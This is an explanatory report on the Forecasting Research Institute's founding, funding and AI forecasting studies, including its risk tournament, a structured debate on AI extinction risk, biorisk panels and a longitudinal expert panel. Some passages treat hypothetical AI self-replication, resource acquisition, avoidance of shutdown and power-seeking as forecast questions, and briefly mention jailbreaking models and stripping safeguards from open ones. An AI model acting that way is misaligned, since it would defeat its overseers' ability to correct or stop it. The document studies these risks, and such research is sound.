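# The Forecasting Research Institute's work on AI: founding, people, main studies and results so far

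## Who founded the institute, who pays for it and what it set out to do

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is an American nonprofit that collects probability estimates on high-stakes questions, such as how quickly AI will improve or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. The estimates come from experts in the subject, people with a proven record of accurate forecasting and, more recently, AI models. FRI also works on bioweapons, nuclear risk and forecasting methods. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, founded it with a small group of colleagues in 2022.

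Informed people disagree widely about what AI will do over the next decade, and they mostly state their views in words too vague to check afterwards. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker behind most of FRI's known funding, gives the example of "probably", which may mean 60% to one speaker and 90% to another. A numerical forecast about a defined event and date can be checked against what happens. Josh Rosenberg (2026), FRI's chief executive, wrote in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop* that he entered the field because many people were making "very intense claims" about AI's near future and he wanted them examined more rigorously. He also wants a record of which groups believed what. For instance, governments listen to economists about AI and jobs, while some AI researchers think the economists are badly mistaken. If both groups record their forecasts now, a policymaker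 in 2030 can see which group was more accurate.

### Superforecasters and the Brier score

Tetlock made his name by checking political experts' predictions against what happened. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, the interviewer summarises his finding as being that an attentive reader of the *New York Times* could at least compete with the specialists. Around 2011 Tetlock entered a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, with a team called the Good Judgment Project, which he led with the decision scientist Barbara Mellers and others. Thousands of volunteers put probabilities on world events, and a small minority, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, stayed more accurate than the rest. They earned the name mostly on short-range geopolitical questions, so it is unclear how far their skill carries over to AI, and even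 less clear how far it extends to forecasts for 2100. Tetlock said in the same interview that his early finding did not justify ignoring subject-matter experts, and FRI usually recruits both superforecasters, for their track record, and domain experts, for their knowledge.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 50% to every question always gives a score of 0.25.

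Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes 70%. If she states 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she states 90% to look decisive, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better. In general, for a belief *q* and a stated probability *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* describes proper scores as a mix of calibration (events given 70% happen about 70% of the time) and informativeness (the events that happened had received high probabilities).

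Scoring forecasts works well for elections and much less well for disasters. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%, both will score almost exactly zero if nothing happens, although their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred and might justify very different policies. Nobody can score a forecast before its resolution, when the question is settled by its stated criteria, and if humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

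### From a tournament to an institute

FRI started from those gaps in its founding announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to do good on the basis of evidence. It described the earlier tournaments as "a proof of concept, rather than a roadmap" for practical use. Its scientific aim was to find ways of handling low probabilities, distant or unobservable outcomes, and topics too complex for a single question. It also wanted to make forecasts useful to decision-makers by asking better questions and mapping where important disagreements lie.

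The announcement came with a list of four projects:

- a proficiency test that would identify accurate forecasters quickly and cheaply, where the normal method is to wait for a long run of questions to resolve;
- "conditional trees" on AI risk, built with domain experts. The idea is to take a remote outcome and look for nearer events that would change its probability if they occurred, so that people know what to watch for;
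- ways of judging answers to questions that will never resolve, or not for generations. One candidate was reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn their reward by predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will answer. The obvious weakness is that two groups with the same blind spot will reward each other for it;
- "Epistemic Audits", meant to help organisations reduce uncertainty and find the disagreements that bear on their choices.

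FRI also promised to analyse the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which more than 200 experts and skilled forecasters had debated and forecast threats to humanity. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and FRI launched publicly around the end of that year. Karger, the economist who became FRI's research director, lists grants for the tournament on his CV from as early as 2020. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave Tetlock money for planning, which is probably why some secondary accounts date FRI to 2021. The better founding date is 2022, which appears in both Karger's CV and the nonprofit register Cause IQ.

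The announcement named a core team of six: Tetlock, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Tegan McCaslin and Zachary Jacobs. Tetlock is chief scientist and keeps his chair at the University of Pennsylvania. The university's *Research Team* page also lists him as board chair of a project on adversarial collaboration, in which scholars who disagree design research together. A March 2026 copy of a company staff page on Longterm Wiki lists him and Mellers as co-founders of Good Judgment Inc, which sells forecasts and training and holds the trademark on the word "superforecaster". Studies in which superforecasters do well are therefore good for a business he helped to start.

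Rosenberg is now chief executive, though he was not the first. The Org's *Page Hedley* lists Hedley as chief executive and senior adviser from December 2022 to July 2023. Hedley is very probably the Michael Page named in the announcement. He had earlier founded a forecasting platform for policymakers at a Washington think tank and advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

Karger's main employer is the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, where he has been an economist since 2021. EconPapers' *Details about Ezra Karger* still listed him there in June 2026. He is a superforecaster and won a public forecasting contest in 2024. He began advising Open Philanthropy in 2023, while it was funding FRI. McCaslin and Jacobs have co-written several of FRI's reports, including those on the XPT and on conditional trees.

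### One main funder

Most of the early tournament funding that Karger lists came from the Musk Foundation, which gave $1.5 million in 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $200,000 that year, and Open Philanthropy gave $275,000 for planning in 2021. Since the launch, the large grants on the public record have come from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose main backers are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

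The institute received its first large award in December 2022. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* lists it as $6,305,675 over three years for a new forecasting platform and experiments on forecasting techniques. Karger's CV lists $5,503,000 for what appears to be the same award. Open Philanthropy revised its figure in June 2023, which may explain the difference. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) lists a renewal in February 2025 of $10,080,000 over three years. This is general support, covering research on how to forecast existential risk, estimates of such risks and the search for early warning signals.

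The remaining awards are for specific projects. Open Philanthropy awarded $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts (*Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*) and $100,000 for a test of language models as forecasters, a collaboration with the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt's lab (*Forecasting Research Institute Forecasting Benchmark*). Three smaller awards went to a project with forecasters who disagree about AI ($150,000), a prize for the written report on the XPT ($75,000) and an analysis of accuracy in past competitions ($60,000). All the awards together come to $17.84 million, about 92% of it from the two big packages.

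This is a lot of money for a research group, and it is recent. FRI had three employees and spent $1.4 million in 2023, according to Intellispect's *Forecasting Research Institute*, an extract from tax filings. The 2025 renewal alone averages $3.36 million a year.

One funder pays for much of FRI's work, and it also funds AI safety work and treats advanced AI as a potential catastrophe. This does not necessarily bias the forecasts, because FRI's participants supply the probabilities and many of the questions will resolve in public. Broad grants also leave FRI more room to choose its own projects than a string of commissions would. The results have not simply matched the funder's concerns, either. Rosenberg writes that he has been surprised by how few experts in AI and policy expect the transformative effects that AI safety circles discuss. He is responding by recruiting more forecasters who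 do expect them, to make the comparison between the two views fairer. That seems reasonable as long as FRI reports the groups separately. If it pooled them, the change in participants would by itself move the headline number.

The funder's influence is more plausible in FRI's choice of subject. The grants for the expert panel and the benchmark both fell under Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk. Rosenberg says that the XPT partly inspired Open Philanthropy to call for proposals on better AI benchmarks, and FRI's $100,000 benchmark grant came through a call of that kind, quite possibly the same one. FRI has also done commissioned research to guide the funder's grantmaking. None of this is improper, since funders are supposed to learn from the people they fund. But if Coefficient Giving acts on FRI's forecasts, that is not an independent endorsement of them.

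The institute's funding is also less secure than the size of its grants suggests. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, which has been inactive since March 30. Important forecasting grants continue through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI. The institute set out to improve forecasting in general, but it now has a strong reason to show that it is useful for AI in particular.

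Some people think FRI should not be funded at all. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold argued that effective altruists had put close to $100 million into forecasting without tangible results, while other causes had freed hens from cages or saved lives from malaria. The forecaster described forecasting as a tool without a problem to solve, which survived because its supporters enjoy it. The post's figure for FRI's grants, "10s of millions", is somewhat high for the awards listed above, though the argument hardly depends on it.

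Rosenberg replied that FRI had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and had advised senior US national security officials, but that he could not publish most of the details. He thinks FRI should be compared with think tanks and with data projects such as Our World in Data, whose benefits are diffuse and hard to measure. In the discussion under the original post, he added that FRI had mostly shown its confidential case studies to its funders and let them judge the value. The funders are therefore best placed to judge whether their grants worked, while outsiders have only citations and a few public examples, the clearest being the benchmark call. Rosenberg concedes "a lot of genuine uncertainty" about whether the research will have enough impact.

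### The AI studies, 2022 to 2026

| Date | Study |
|---|---|
| June–October 2022 | The XPT, a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI |
| August 2023 | Full report on the XPT |
| January 2024 | Report on a structured debate between people worried about AI and sceptics |
| August 2024 | Conditional trees: a search for early indicators of AI risk |
| 2024 | ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI models as forecasters |
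| 2025 | Expert panel on AI and biological risk |
| 2025 | Start of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys |
| 2026 | Working paper on the economic effects of AI |
| September 2026 | The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of catastrophe probabilities from AI models |

The institute had promised to carry out its projects over two years, and on AI it largely did. The XPT report came out in the first year, and the work on conditional trees, the only one of the four projects specifically about AI, appeared on the EA Forum's *Forecasting Research Institute* page on August 12, 2024. Karger lists two working papers on unresolvable questions, one on reciprocal scoring and one on prediction markets that settle without an observed outcome. He has another, with Tetlock and the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, on finding skilled forecasters sooner, which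 was the purpose of the proficiency test. The audits are harder to trace, but they may have become the institute's confidential work for companies and agencies.

The bigger change is that much of the table now consists of two kinds of work the announcement didn't mention, forecasting by AI models and surveys of the same panel of experts year after year. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper, and he plans to put much more of FRI's effort into benchmarks and tools for that. He says most of FRI's funding has already gone to forecasts about AI or to automating forecasting research. One critic in the forum discussion concluded that FRI should therefore compete for money with the rest of AI safety and meet the higher standard that implies. Rosenberg broadly agreed with the comparison.

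## The 2022 risk tournament and the debate that followed

FRI's researchers ran the XPT to see whether people who disagree about threats to humanity can change each other's minds. Eighty-nine superforecasters and 80 domain experts forecast 172 questions on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some questions would resolve within three years, while others ran to 2100. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risk in general.

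The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined teams within their own group, debated their reasons and revised their forecasts. Next, FRI brought the two groups together, and each tried to persuade the other before everyone entered final forecasts. FRI paid for accuracy and also gave prizes for written explanations that helped others forecast better, so participants had a reason to share their best arguments.

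### Paying for forecasts nobody can check

Paying forecasters for accuracy is easy when a question resolves in 2024 but doesn't work when it resolves in 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) described existential risk as "an extreme-stakes domain with slow accuracy feedback" and argued that ordinary tournaments suit it badly. FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring for its long-range questions.

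*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the method. The organiser recruits people with strong records, splits them into two independent teams and pays each person more the closer her forecast is to the other team's median. If she thinks the other team is careful and honest, her best guess at their answer is her own best guess at the truth. The blogger Scott Alexander explained this as a Schelling point, an answer that people settle on without talking because each expects the others to pick it (*Mantic Monday 11/15*, Astral Codex Ten).

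People can also settle on a lazy answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who alone switches to a different number loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that one of the three always does the serious modelling, and they expect such modelling to lead to a single answer, they can win only by saying 500 million.

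Private knowledge is also a problem, because a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if the other team hasn't seen it. Large teams make this less likely. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Shared bias is harder to fix. A forecaster who thinks the other team is too relaxed about AI earns more by submitting that team's forecast than her own. Karger and colleagues propose recruiting people with such good records that nobody expects them to be biased. That is reasonable for elections, but nobody has a record of forecasting human extinction. In an experiment on questions that resolved, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under ordinary scoring, and both groups beat a control group with no accuracy incentive. So the method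 does get people to try, but the experiment could not test whether trying helps with questions about 2100.

### Months of argument, little movement

The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about the other extinction risks, but the gap was much wider for AI. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger gives figures of 6% and 1% for extinction from any cause.

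Long timelines explain only part of the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk. When FRI asked them to assume that AI roughly as capable as people, or transformative in its effects, would arrive by 2070, their estimate rose more than fourfold, but only to about 1%. Both groups still gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks.

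Months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that this is less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when the outcome will come too late to embarrass them, than if both sides had been weighing the evidence methodically. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

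Several participants offered more mundane explanations: people were tired by the time the two groups met, posting in the later discussions was optional, and comment threads made it hard to find out why a stranger disagreed. About half the experts dropped out during the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

By FRI's figures, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in that movement have worried about AI extinction for years, so the expert median may partly reflect how FRI recruited. FRI advertised on blogs and Twitter and approached universities and labs, and months of unusual part-time work would appeal most to people who already took these risks seriously. The 42% covers all 80 experts, so the share among the AI specialists could be higher or lower. Karger says in the interview that the experts' extinction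 estimates roughly matched those in earlier studies, which is some reassurance, although worried people may also be more likely to answer those surveys.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers, at least among the public. Alongside the tournament, FRI surveyed college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. According to a post Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, their median estimate of extinction was 5% under one wording and about 1 in 15 million under another, which asked for odds and gave different examples. Practised forecasters' estimates probably vary less with wording, but the survey is still a reason not to treat 0.38% as accurate to two digits.

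### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. FRI published the scores that September in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance. The educated public sample did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at roughly the 3rd percentile.

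*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI's summary of the results, reports that individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

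Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH contains competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions across dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. The Brier scores treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

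| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' Brier score | Superforecasters' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 0.618 | 0.823 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 0.563 | 0.861 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 0.319 | 0.638 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 0.835 | 0.955 |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' score is (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.835 and the superforecasters' is (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.955. The scores look similar even though the experts gave the event nearly four times the probability, because squared error differs little between small probabilities when the event happens.

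The experts had expected AI to win a gold medal in 2030, and the superforecasters had expected it in 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025 without solving the hardest problem. A year later, several systems had perfect scores, according to the forum post *hurtling through 2026*.

The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but not overall, probably in part because of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. In both fields the experts expected more progress, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

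In this sample, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero, so neither side of the AI debate can claim to have the better forecasters. FRI had hoped that short-run scores would help people decide whose long-run views to trust, but these results gave them no basis for doing so.

Track records can still be useful. The 38 questions ranged from bioweapons to carbon capture, and skill at forecasting the price of hydrogen may have little to do with skill at judging AI. On the AI questions alone, the more worried group did better. But the four results in the table are close to being one event, language models improving faster than people expected, so they are much weaker evidence than four independent successes. Someone who is right about how fast AI improves can also be wrong about whether it will kill people. More questions resolve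 in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that human-level general AI exists. The experts gave that a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

### Twenty-two people and 250 possible cruxes

After the XPT, Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a few months of discussion, shared with a dozen other questions, was not enough to absorb them. FRI had already run a relevant follow-up study in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration between 11 AI "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants.

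The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom FRI expected to give more than 10%. FRI found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because FRI chose people for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the groups doesn't show how divided opinion is in general.

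Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's view. In a closing survey, the concerned group correctly reported the sceptics' main points, which were that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. The sceptics could explain just as well why the concerned group feared fast progress, careless developers and AIs that seek power because it helps with almost any goal.

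The sceptics and the concerned participants still disagreed after the debate. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the political response to AI that spring rather than anything the sceptics had said. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours of debate would have produced agreement.

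"Existential catastrophe" here meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. Some readers objected that AI could take over the world and leave many people alive. The groups were still far apart on the looser question of whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, with a median of 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics.

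Staff and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. It also considered suggestions that AI experts had made for its conditional-trees study, which also looked for informative questions.

Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated each question's value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to change her estimate. In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, and in that case she would go up to 28%. Her estimate if it does not happen must then be 15.7%, because the two cases have to average out at 20%. Their figures correspond to this formula:

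value = 0.35 × *D*(0.28, 0.20) + 0.65 × *D*(0.157, 0.20)

Here *D*(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)), a standard measure of how far a belief has moved from *q* to *p*. With logarithms to base 10, the value is 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 ≈ 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would be worth 0.217 to Alice, so this question is worth about 2% as much. It would have been among the better cruxes for the concerned group.

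The answer to an informative question can still increase disagreement, so the researchers also calculated how much disagreement would remain, on average, once the answer was known. The best question by this measure was whether METR, an organisation that checks AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

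The median pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, are 22.7 percentage points apart. If the question resolved yes, the gap would grow to about 30.3 points, because the concerned participant would become much more worried and the sceptic would barely move. If it resolved no, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. The pair's combined probability of a yes is 22.2%, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

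That leaves nearly all of the disagreement in place. Karger said he was "saddest" about this result, since events could have settled the dispute if it had depended on what happened in the short term. Several cruxes together might reduce it more, but FRI did not ask for forecasts that combined them. Arithmetic also limits how much any question can be expected to move a sceptic, because someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever rising above 1%.

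Another crux, the most informative 2030 question for the concerned group, was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates. A yes would have lowered the concerned group's median risk estimate to 6% and left the median sceptic's unchanged. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds. Participants disagreed about what explosive economic growth by 2070 would imply. Ten thought it would mean more risk, eight less, and four no difference.

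The two sides were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of cognitive work. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40% to at least one of several terrible outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in well-being. These figures are closer partly because the list of outcomes is longer. Even before 2100, the sceptics gave a 7.6% chance to at least one of them, far above their figure for existential catastrophe. Timing also explains much of the smaller gap, since the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

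Few of the cruxes can be settled yet. A question can resolve yes early, but it can't resolve no until its deadline, and on the METR question mainly a no would bring the two sides closer together. One crux that can already be checked is whether AI would solve new mathematical problems, to which the sceptics gave a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%. According to *hurtling through 2026*, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions in 2026 with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples, so the answer is yes on any ordinary reading. By the participants' own forecasts, this should make little difference to their views. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% after a yes and about 24% after a no, while the sceptics' was 0.12% after a yes and 0.10% after a no.

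## Expert panels on biological risk and AI progress

After the XPT, FRI turned to nearer-term events with measurable warning signs. In July 2025 it published a study of whether AI would make a human-caused epidemic more likely. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. Twenty-seven of the experts reported knowledge of both biosecurity and laboratory work.

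In FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. FRI then asked participants what the risk would be if AI reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The generalists gave similar answers.

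The full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median participant expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, FRI then found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025, before FRI had published the forecasts.

Participants thought policy could remove most of the added risk. In another scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies guarded their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and the law required DNA-synthesis companies to screen customers and orders. The lower estimate also depended on leading models staying proprietary, presumably because anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards.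 Together, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

### A high test score, but little help in the laboratory

An AI can do well on a virology test without being much use to a beginner in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much AI helped 153 people with little or no laboratory experience do laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 77 participants could use leading AI models and the internet, while 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

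Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and usually got further through the steps. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Far fewer people finished than they had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a modest one.

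Experts write the test questions in technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong. A beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a mistake, and some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The participants may also have used AI badly, since 40% of those who had it never uploaded an image. But heavier users did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is not a good guide to what the much stronger models of December 2026 can do for a beginner.

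Forecasters had expected AI to help beginners much more than it did. Before the results came out, FRI surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report median forecasts of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, but the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. In FRI's other study, by contrast, participants underestimated AI, expecting it to pass the virology test later than it did.

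After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 0.3% is a little odd, because AI had already passed the virology test when FRI ran this survey, and the earlier panel had said that passing it would mean a risk of 1.5%. The two panels were made up of different people, and some forecasters may not have known about the result, but the gap still suggests that people overstate how much a hypothetical event would change their minds. Parry and colleagues also asked about a future trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, and the median risk estimate rose to 0.7%. If someone runs that trial, FRI can check whether the forecasters' estimates rise that much.

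### A panel that answers every month

FRI uses the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to question the same people repeatedly as events unfold. The panel began in June 2025 and is meant to run for three years, with a new set of questions, called a wave, about once a month. At launch it had 339 experts: 119 in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

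In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say they looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. This makes LEAP a better guide to expert opinion than the XPT, which drew many of its experts from the effective altruism movement. The expert groups differed very little from one another; economists, for example, were not noticeably more sceptical than people who work in the AI industry.

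When a question asks for a quantity, panelists give three numbers: a median, a low figure with a 25% chance that the outcome falls below it, and a high figure with a 25% chance that the outcome exceeds it. FRI scores each number with a lopsided penalty. For a forecast *q* at level *τ* and an outcome *x*, the penalty is:

*τ*(*x* − *q*) if *x* is above *q*, and (1 − *τ*)(*q* − *x*) if *x* is below *q*

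Suppose a panelist gives 9% as her low figure for the share of work hours that AI assists. The penalty is 0.25 × 4 = 1 if the true share is 13%, and 0.75 × 4 = 3 if it is 5%. Because the penalty for overshooting is three times the penalty for undershooting by the same amount, she does best by giving a number that she thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below.

The three numbers also let Murphy and colleagues separate two kinds of spread in the forecasts that a median doesn't show. Panelists' uncertainty about their own answers accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between panelists for 51%. A quarter of the experts, for example, gave AI more than an 81% chance of helping to solve a famous mathematical problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it less than 30%.

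### What the 23% meant

FRI settles most LEAP questions with public data, but no agency publishes a figure for how fast AI is progressing in general. So FRI described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, in the moderate one it is an effective collaborator, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best human workers. FRI will ask the panel in December 2030 which scenario fits best, and in 2025 it asked panelists to predict what percentage would choose each.

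The average expert expected 23% of panelists in 2030 to choose rapid progress and 28% to choose slow progress. In the first version of their paper, Murphy and colleagues reported these shares as the probabilities of rapid and slow progress, but a share of votes is different from a probability. Suppose Ben is sure that exactly 23% of panelists will choose rapid progress. Clara thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose it, and that otherwise nobody will. Both expect an average share of 23%, although Ben is certain that most panelists will choose something else. At most, the figure means there is a 23% chance that a panelist picked at random in 2030 will choose rapid progress.

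Readers pointed this out on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025. FRI first agreed to clarify that panelists were choosing the best match among three scenarios, and within weeks it had also corrected the main error. The revised text gives 23% as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose rapid progress. The "23% chance" had been one of FRI's main findings at launch.

Some readers also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher and AI that could do about half of day-long freelance programming jobs. One author replied that people who expected even less could still choose it as the closest match, and that some panelists thought AI had already reached that level. The scenario also said AI would rarely find novel solutions to difficult problems, but AI's results in mathematics in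 2026 have already contradicted this. In 2030, panelists may have to weigh extraordinary progress in mathematics against clumsy robots, and they could agree on all the facts but still choose different scenarios.

### How LEAP's forecasts have done

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

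It took about a year. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs by computer, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

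The experts may still score well on the earliest date. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview with Dan Mayland, explains the rules. The Clay institute must accept the solution. It does so only after the solution has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians generally accept it. If AI only assisted, five specialists would also have to judge that its contribution was original, important and unlikely to have been made without AI. A proof from late 2026 cannot meet the two-year rule before late 2028, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve no, giving the median expert's 10% forecast an excellent Brier score of 0.01. If the institute accepts a proof by the end of 2030, the 20% forecast for that date will get a poor score of 0.64.

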